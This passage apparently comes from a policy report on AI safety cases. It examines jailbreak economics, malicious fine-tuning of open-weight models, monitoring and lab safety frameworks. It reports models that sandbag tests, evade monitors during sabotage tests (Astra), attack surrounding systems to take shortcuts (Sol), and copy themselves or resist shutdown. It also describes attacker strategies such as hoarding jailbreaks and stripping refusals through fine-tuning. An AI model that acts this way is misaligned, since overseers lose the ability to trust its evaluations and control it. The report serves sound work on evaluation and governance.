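That works only for jailbreaks that someone has published or put up for sale. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak lowers its value, because defenders can then find and patch it more easily. More capable models are also more attractive targets. An attacker with a good jailbreak may therefore save it for a later model, while a red-teamer earns a bonus by revealing it now. A developer that has seen few successful attacks on its current model shouldn't assume that attackers have no better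 jailbreaks in reserve.

### Do the separate tests assume independence?

Bans depend on the classifiers to flag requests, so the method doesn't simply multiply the safeguards' failure rates. If a red-teamer finds a jailbreak that the classifiers miss, the main test records no bans and adds no time for them, so the developer doesn't take credit for bans that would never happen.

The delay from each ban is less certain. In the earlier example, the developer added 3 days for each of four bans. An attacker who bought a batch of verified accounts at the start might lose only 3 days in total, which would cut the time from 22 days to 13. Clymer and colleagues require a cautious estimate of the delay from bans, but a cautious estimate for replacing one account could still be too high for an attacker who buys several at once.

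The daily updates raise a similar problem. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update. The paper assumes that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so during tests the developer patches the jailbreak after every three answered requests. But an attacker could collect 60 answers in one night and use them over the following weeks. The next day's update would come too late to prevent this, and the test would miss the problem because its patches come sooner. This strategy is limited because novices may not know all their questions in advance, but they could ask the assistant for a complete plan.

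### One published jailbreak affects every attacker

A universal jailbreak is a common-cause failure across users as well as safeguards, but the uplift model treats attempts as independent. This hides the possibility of several successes in the same year. It doesn't distort the average number of successes, since averages add up whether or not the attempts are related.

In the invented example, a permanent universal jailbreak would eventually raise the uplift from 0.0067 to about 0.04 successes a year, a factor of six. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. If news of it doubled the number of attempts, the uplift would be about twelve times the original figure. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Here, the developer would enter a higher number of attempts.

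The developer must also notice the jailbreak. In one of the paper's claims, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, although a footnote suggests that it includes the time needed to notice it. If the month starts only once the developer notices, a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for more than two months uses up the whole margin in the published run. For comparison, Anthropic's missing classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

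A jailbreak that spreads widely is at least easier to find than one that a few people keep to themselves, so the failures that help the most attackers are also the most likely to be found quickly. Developers also need to judge which jailbreaks matter most, and Anthropic published a draft severity scale for them in 2026.

A month would still be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method doesn't work for such threats and leave them to future research.

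### Theft and other exclusions

The developer measures risk for only one type of attacker and one route to harm. It claims, based on expert judgement of the model's capabilities, that the assistant couldn't push the risk above the threshold in any other way. That judgement may be enough to leave out governments that already have weapons programmes, but the claim needs separate support for each group, such as trained scientists who lack one particular skill.

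Another claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own policies and a one-sentence judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That judgement is doubtful for states that could steal the weights, and a policy of keeping safeguards on is weak evidence that they are on.

Suppose the assistant in the table has a 2% chance each year of being stolen and then leaked to the kind of attackers the model covers. The chance of a leak within ten years is about 18%. Nobody can recall leaked copies, so if the assistant were still worth using in the tenth year, the expected uplift that year would be about 0.013 successes instead of 0.0067. That is above the threshold of 0.01, and red-teaming on the developer's servers would not reveal it.

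Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, likewise presents it as one possible approach. A developer could extend the model to cover theft by adding a term that uses the unguarded success curve and gives no credit for filters. The next term to add would cover users whose requests bypass the filters by mistake.

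### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on what a model is unable to do from those based on controls. The company published a case of the first kind the same year, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers would reject.

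Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six of them spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that a case supposedly about the model's inability also took credit for human oversight.

DeepMind had argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances and can use them. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. But the high bar for stealth depended on a claim that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, and on AI systems getting comparable supervision.

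The reviewers wrote that "oversight is assumed, not evidenced". DeepMind's diagram cited threat modelling and examples to support the claim about employees, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offered counterexamples, including a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out mistaken orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

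Both were accidents, and Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, and it got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it. Another reason for doubt came from one of DeepMind's own tests, in which, according to Barrett and colleagues, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

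The evidence about the model's abilities was also narrower than it looked. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether a model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers thought the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. They also objected that a model with some strategic awareness could fail the tests on purpose, which makes the evidence circular in the same way as Anthropic's evidence for its claim about covert capabilities.

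DeepMind had listed many of these objections itself, but it didn't estimate the risk they left or give a reason for accepting it. By contrast, an uplift model would let a reviewer change the figure for oversight and see how much the total changed.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, in which case its gaps would matter less. They praised its clear structure and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field. Their objections undermine the argument for safety but are not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully.

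One of their recommendations is that developers give reviewers evidence, such as logs and monitor output, that controls were actually applied in the setting the safety case covers. This would help with any safety case that relies on controls. Reviewers who asked for such evidence could have discovered that Anthropic's classifiers were missing.

### Should AI developers follow older industries more closely?

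Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety and law researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases take their name from safety engineering but not enough of its method. In much of the AI literature, researchers consider a model only when its developer is about to release it, and argue that it is safe because tests found no unacceptable behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their products, but their case for safety rests mainly on design decisions made throughout development.

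In established practice, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful and record the remaining risk for a named person or organisation to accept. British regulators also expect companies to reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

By this standard, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper starts late, because it adds safeguards around an assistant that is already dangerous. The paper discusses removing dangerous knowledge from the model only in an appendix, partly because current methods are fragile. But unlike filters, removal could also reduce the harm from a stolen copy of the model, at least if the thief couldn't restore the knowledge.

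The British rule is also stricter than a threshold. In the invented example, the uplift of 0.0067 is below the developer's threshold of 0.01, so the developer could stop there. Under the British rule, it would also have to make any further improvement that was cheap relative to the risk it removed. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to respond as quickly as they can even when the risk is below the threshold, but their safety case doesn't require it.

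The York researchers criticize AI safety cases for neglecting what happens over a system's life. That criticism applies less to this safety case, which makes testing after release a condition of safety. Their own example of managing weapons risk is less precise than this one about how much credit each mitigation deserves. It starts with training on human feedback, then adds training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules, to reduce the remaining risk. They give no failure rate for either method and don't consider whether one jailbreak could defeat both. A developer following their process would still need red-team measurements like those in the uplift model to decide how much credit to give each method.

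## OpenAI's open-weight models and an estimate that gives safeguards no credit

A developer learns little about the risk of publishing a model's weights by red-teaming its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Such a user, like someone who stole the weights, faces no classifiers or account bans and can train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, so the concern is highly motivated attackers, against whom refusals are least reliable.

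*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) measures how much more dangerous open models become once someone removes their safeguards. In tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on biology, chemistry and hacking, this difference grew with model size. Testing the released version with its safeguards in place will therefore tend to understate the danger most for the largest models.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

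OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead used what they call malicious fine-tuning, training the larger OpenAI model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers have.

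The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. For comparison, the researchers tested three open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. They removed o3's refusals for the biology tests.

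### The scores

The model scores below are percentages from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary of the study. The expert figures come from OpenAI.

| Biology test | gpt-oss as released | After malicious fine-tuning | Best other open-weight model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
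| Obscure practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the long questions only because it refused to answer them. Removing the refusals raised the score to 62.5, and the browser and biology training added another nine points. On the two protocol tests, where refusals had not lowered the score, the extra training added less than three points.

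Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge, while the model card and Papernotes put o3 first. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Training for hacking achieved even less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and no model could complete any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

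An attacker could also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues model the chance of success within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α is below 1 if attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. If p is 5%, 27 independent attempts have a 75% chance of producing at least one success, but if α were 0.5, reaching that chance would take about 730. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimate that solving three quarters of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. That many might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

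OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### A threshold that outsiders can't check

Every model in the table beat the experts on the long questions once it stopped refusing, so the case for "below High" depended heavily on the protocol tests. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, pointed out that o3 had already exceeded the expert level in three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols.

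When METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, the company replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, which it did not share. Readers therefore know that the fine-tuned model was worse than experts at finding faulty protocols, but not how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later conclude that the model had been High all along. Greenblatt still thought the release made people safer on balance.

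The reviewers improved the study. The biosecurity group SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It corrected a protocol test that had overstated performance, trained the model on more protocols with deliberate errors, and added the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model can't find online. It also separated refusals from genuine failures. It declined a recommendation to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test because it expected little gain.

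By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of METR's six most urgent recommendations, all except the request for clear criteria. But OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Its discussion of the thresholds originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft, but METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request.

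### What the estimate bounds

OpenAI's test assumes that filters, bans and refusals always fail, which means their conditional failure probability in the formula for residual risk is 1. The result would still hold if a classifier failed or someone stole the model, so in that respect it is an upper bound. But it measures capability, and to turn it into a risk estimate, OpenAI would still need to know how many people would try to misuse the model and how much harm they would do.

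Attackers might get more out of the model than the test did. OpenAI says its hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or techniques could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues list several things they didn't try, such as having the model delegate work to copies of itself, and they describe their training data as small and incomplete. Published weights stay available, so attackers can also apply techniques invented later. The study also left out better-resourced organisations. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result, which others could misuse.

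Limiting the biology in a model's training data might still deserve credit as a safeguard, because the developer does it before the weights exist. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, so the halving earned little credit. The simulated attacker also never trained gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed, so the estimate still assumes that real attackers won't either.

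Other evidence on filtering is more encouraging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning dangerous biology than safeguards added after the main training did. But *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of models that work with proteins, found that filtering was effective but that its effect did not necessarily last through fine-tuning. A developer can fairly take credit for whatever protection remains after a serious attempt to train the knowledge back in.

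### "No worse than what is already public"

The idea behind the relative question is sound, because a published model, like a stolen one, adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally useful one. OpenAI's comparison also tended to overstate the danger its own model added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the three rival models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

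But relative risk can be close to zero for every developer while the total is high. In the previous section's invented example, an assistant without safeguards adds about 0.04 successful attacks a year. If such a model is already public, the developers of a second and a third can each truthfully report that theirs adds almost nothing. Only the first developer's estimate, if any, would include the 0.04.

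The baseline also rises as better open-weight models are released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on a test, models become dangerous at 50, and developers regard 3 points as insignificant. Seven releases, each 3 points better than the last, would bring the best score to 51 without any of them significantly advancing the frontier. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. thezvi thinks OpenAI's combination of an absolute and a relative limit is the right rule, provided that the company would have withheld the model for failing either one.

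Test scores can also miss ways a new model makes misuse easier. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end processor, while one of its rivals, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. An attacker might prefer the smaller model even if the two scored the same. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

The clearest example of a similar test in 2026 comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that released the weights of its Inkling model in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do, alongside internal tests and work by four outside organisations. For chemical, biological and hacking risks, its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions versions of the model with suppressed refusals but gives no scores for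 them.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. But its overall conclusion still depends on the comparison with existing models, which had become much less demanding in a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, gpt-oss-120b had scored 14.9% without tools. Inkling scored 29.7%, and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that was already public, scored 40.1%. These scores show how capable a new model can now be without exceeding what is already public, though they don't measure danger.

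Researchers increasingly treat the test as a requirement. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes users could make, such as merging the model with another. The Singapore Consensus agrees that worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning, but says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. It is hard to tell how many developers run such tests but don't publish the results.

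### Should developers test closed models in the same way?

Someone who steals a closed model can use it like an open one, so the same test would show how much harm a theft could cause. thezvi would like fine-tuned testing to become the gold standard for closed models too. He quotes Steven Adler, who says OpenAI once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, did not keep the promise, and later quietly removed it.

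Part of the test is already in use. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of its closed flagship model, including one without biological safeguards. Testing that version shows what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Malicious fine-tuning would be a way to measure how much more harmful the thief could then make it.

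Testing the layers separately also showed that an early version of the model, with the classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, even without the classifiers.

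The main objection to a worst-case score is that it would overstate a closed model's present risk, since most attackers don't have the weights. That is true if the developer reports the score as the risk itself. Suppose the safeguarded assistant in the earlier example adds 0.0067 successful attacks a year, a fine-tuned stolen copy would add 0.06, and there is a 2% chance that such a copy is in circulation. The expected increase is 0.98 × 0.0067 + 0.02 × 0.06, or about 0.0078 attacks a year. Reporting 0.06 would overstate the risk almost eightfold. But the developer needs the 0.06 to calculate the smaller figure, and anyone who doubts the 2% can use another number.

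The test also creates a version of the model that is more dangerous than the original. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. A company that makes such a version of a stronger closed model has to guard it at least as well as the original, or delete it once the tests are done.

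## What company frameworks and laws say about counting mitigations

Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, where filters and bans can work, so developers want safety cases to count these mitigations. The rules for counting them come mainly from frameworks that the developers write themselves. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company tests for, which safeguards it will add, and who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

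Some of these documents are voluntary, and others are written to comply with laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and its latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since July 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's SB 53 and other regulations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also the company's own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. For Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, this section uses the September 2025 version.

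Voluntary and legal frameworks can exclude different harms. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so an attack that killed 200 people would count only under that one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
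|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the danger threshold | Capability or usage | Capability with refusals removed | Capability without mitigations | Mainly capability |
| Test that safeguards must help to meet | "A strong argument" that harm won't become much likelier | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that the company's reviewers accept | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin |
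| Attackers that the security standard may leave out | Strong state programmes and the insiders with the best access | None named | Those above the recommended RAND level | Not insiders or outside groups without state backing |
| Duty when a safeguard fails | Report it, usually in the next Risk Report | Review whether the safeguards are still sufficient | Revise the safety case if necessary | Update the report on the model if the case for it no longer holds |

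### Thresholds before mitigations, acceptance after

OpenAI measures a model's abilities on a version that almost never refuses, using the best settings and tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound, since attackers may find better methods later. If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, safeguards must also meet this standard during development.

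OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question scores zero on these tests, however long an attacker would need to get past its refusals. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by defining its critical capability levels as abilities that, without mitigations, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misaligned AI and applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". Limiting a model's access is also one of the mitigations that Anthropic recommends, so a developer could limit access, conclude that its model is below the threshold, and never have to argue that the limits would hold. Anthropic has not done this, since its 2026 reports analyse misalignment at length.

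A company can also exclude a danger before it sets any threshold. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it meets five criteria, including that tests can measure the relevant abilities. Fukushima's owner similarly said it left tsunamis out of its estimate because no established method existed. OpenAI still works on some risks that fail its criteria, such as models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, but it has no capability thresholds for them, so a bad result wouldn't automatically block a release.

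### Safety margins

Of the four texts in the table, only the EU Code makes a safety margin a general duty. The margin must account for abilities that improve after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that somebody circumvents or switches off. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives one example of the company's margins. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a sensible margin for capability, but it doesn't allow for a safeguard that works less well than expected.

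With its safeguards, the invented assistant in the misuse safety case adds 0.0067 successful attacks a year, against a limit of 0.01. A developer that wanted a threefold margin in case the safeguards were weaker than they seemed would need an estimate below about 0.0033, so it would have to improve them before release. The risk would still exceed the limit if the safeguards stopped working altogether.

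### What evidence earns credit

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most detailed requirements. Its staff must list the ways severe harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score counts as passing. The resulting Safeguards Report must also assess the residual risk and state the limits of the evidence.

Many of the suggested measurements are good, including how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how many accounts they can open unnoticed and how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak. To test a monitor, red-teamers may train a model to be as hostile as they like and see whether the monitor catches it. This comes close to measuring the conditional failure probability.

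Another suggestion is to count the jailbreaks that monitoring and user reports found in earlier releases. A low count would be circular evidence on its own, because it shows that jailbreaks are rare only if monitoring and user reports catch most of them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to address "all plausible known vectors" of harm, with one or more claims about safeguards for each. It doesn't specify how to combine two safeguards that might fail together, whereas chemical plants may credit a safeguard only if it is independent of the others. It also doesn't include the passing scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, faults the safeguard standards mainly because it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

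Anthropic asks for arguments rather than a list of tests. For known chemical and biological weapons, it wants a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to judge the arguments.

Anthropic's best rule on evidence is its recommendation that, once AI can automate research, developers carefully analyse whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. This directly addresses circular credit, and it would be useful earlier too, because the company's August estimate already depended on the models being bad at hiding what they do.

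Under the EU Code, the more a decision to accept a risk depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test that safeguard, including with jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. The developer also has to consider whether anyone has already bypassed or disabled the safeguard, and how likely it is to become less effective. A developer that tested its filters only through its public product would have trouble meeting this standard if contractors reached the model by another route.

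California's law is less demanding. A large developer must publish how it assesses its mitigations, reviews them before a release, and uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't set a level of proof. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans a roughly yearly outside review of whether it follows its own policy, but this will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might not learn whether a filter was on.

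Anthropic requires an outside review of a report's substance in only two cases. The first is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, requests one. The second is when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions.

### Which attackers may be left out

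Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, whose security standard doesn't cover the strongest state programmes or the insiders with the best access. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that by the time AI can automate research, a developer's controls should restrain even malicious employees with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

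The EU Code requires each signatory to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outside groups without state backing, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The Code doesn't specify how capable an insider the controls must stop. It also doesn't name states, so a signatory could try to argue that it doesn't expect them to attack, though that would be hard to believe for the most capable models.

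A capability threshold can also leave out some attackers. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers models that help novices make known weapons. Its Critical threshold covers models that help experts develop new ones or that can do all the work themselves. A model that helped only experts, and only with known weapons, would reach neither threshold. Leaving out this case is reasonable only if AI would give such experts little help, which needs separate evidence.

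SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders. It doesn't set a minimum strength of attacker.

### What happens when a safeguard fails

Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them, or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It usually reports a deviation in the next Risk Report, and these appear every three to six months. It also publishes analyses between reports, but only when it has a more capable or more dangerous model, not when a safeguard breaks. For example, the gap left by the missing bioweapon classifiers ended in April 2026, and Anthropic described it in the August report.

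Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, its staff must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for this and doesn't commit OpenAI to restricting the model in the meantime.

The Code comes closest to ensuring that a safety case's failure is noticed. It requires developers to record why they consider a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. If there are good grounds to think the reasoning no longer holds, they must reassess the risks and update their report to the EU's AI Office. Eleven months without classifiers would probably have triggered this requirement, even if nobody came to harm.

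Duties to report incidents have shorter deadlines but cover less. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the law's definition requires actual harm, and a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft by a state that then used the model quietly. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach such as a theft of weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

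California's definition includes one kind of failure that need not cause injury. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Forgetting to switch on a filter involves no deception by the model, so it would probably not count.

### "Sufficiently minimize" in practice

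In September 2026 OpenAI applied its test to GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking. In the 2025 framework, the company had said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It had also said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. By then it had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework. Most of the old text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

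On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating, described the safeguards that a model with that rating needs, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company deserves credit for having slowed down at considerable cost. But it first published the standard for safeguards in the same announcement as its conclusion, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had set the standard before it knew the results.

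The announcement also shows how much the test leaves to judgement. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, down from 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would get at least one answer from the model alone about 59% of the time. Classifiers, account checks and later detection have to deal with those answers. OpenAI described these layers but did not estimate how often an attacker would get past all of them.

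Monitoring is a harder case. When a model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the argument for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it could also deliberately do badly in a test without being detected. OpenAI answers that it relies mainly on the model's alignment and uses monitoring as an extra layer, and that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade detection.

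Those instructions make the tests informative, because a monitor's failure rate matters most when a model is trying to hide. The results justify some credit for monitoring against careless or open misbehaviour, but much less against a model that conceals its aims. In that case, nearly all the credit has to come from evidence of alignment. Some of that evidence is encouraging. In simulated hacking exercises with tempting shortcuts, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

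### How graders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' documents with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Graders from the research organisation SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they quoted the relevant passage and suggested an improvement.

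Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Mitigating risks | 21% | 54% |
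| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The second row matters most for residual risk. The graders wanted each company to state the largest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and then to pair measures of danger with measures of control. For example, if a model can guide a novice through most of a weapons protocol, the company could require that red-teamers take at least a set number of days to get that guidance. Risk modelling should then show that this delay keeps the remaining risk below the stated limit. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

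Stelling and colleagues point out that if a company states no limit on risk, its choice of mitigations in effect defines what risk is acceptable. Whatever risk remains after those mitigations counts as acceptable, so no evidence about a safeguard could show that it was inadequate.

The graders judged only what companies had written, and they mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was good. They also used a standard that SaferAI itself had helped develop. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% doesn't describe the current text.

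### One company's added risk and everyone's

Whether a safeguard gets full credit or none can depend on how the developer measures risk. It can measure marginal risk, which is the risk its own model adds given what all the other developers are doing, or the total risk if every developer made the same choice.

Suppose several developers offer assistants like the invented one, and attackers always use the least protected. The figures are successful attacks per year.

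| What the other developers do | Total if this developer uses safeguards | Total if it doesn't | Credit for its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use equally good safeguards | 0.0067 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| At least one uses none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

As with open-weight releases, the marginal argument in the second row holds for each developer separately. If they all act on it, no single company can bring the risk back down. A developer that instead considered what would happen if all developers made the same choice would find that the safeguards prevented 0.033 attacks a year, whatever its rivals were doing.

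Marginal risk is still a reasonable guide to some decisions. Safeguards block honest users as well, and a company that turns away security researchers gains nothing if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The EU Code applies a version of this argument to security, exempting developers from its security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

OpenAI allows marginal risk to be considered in two cases. When its advisers decide whether safeguards are sufficient, they may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, show that it doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

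In the example, those conditions offer little protection. The total is already 0.04, so OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until its own assistant allowed 0.039 attacks a year without raising the total, and it would still be more protective than its rival. If the rival later repaired its safeguards, the total would fall only to 0.039, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own.

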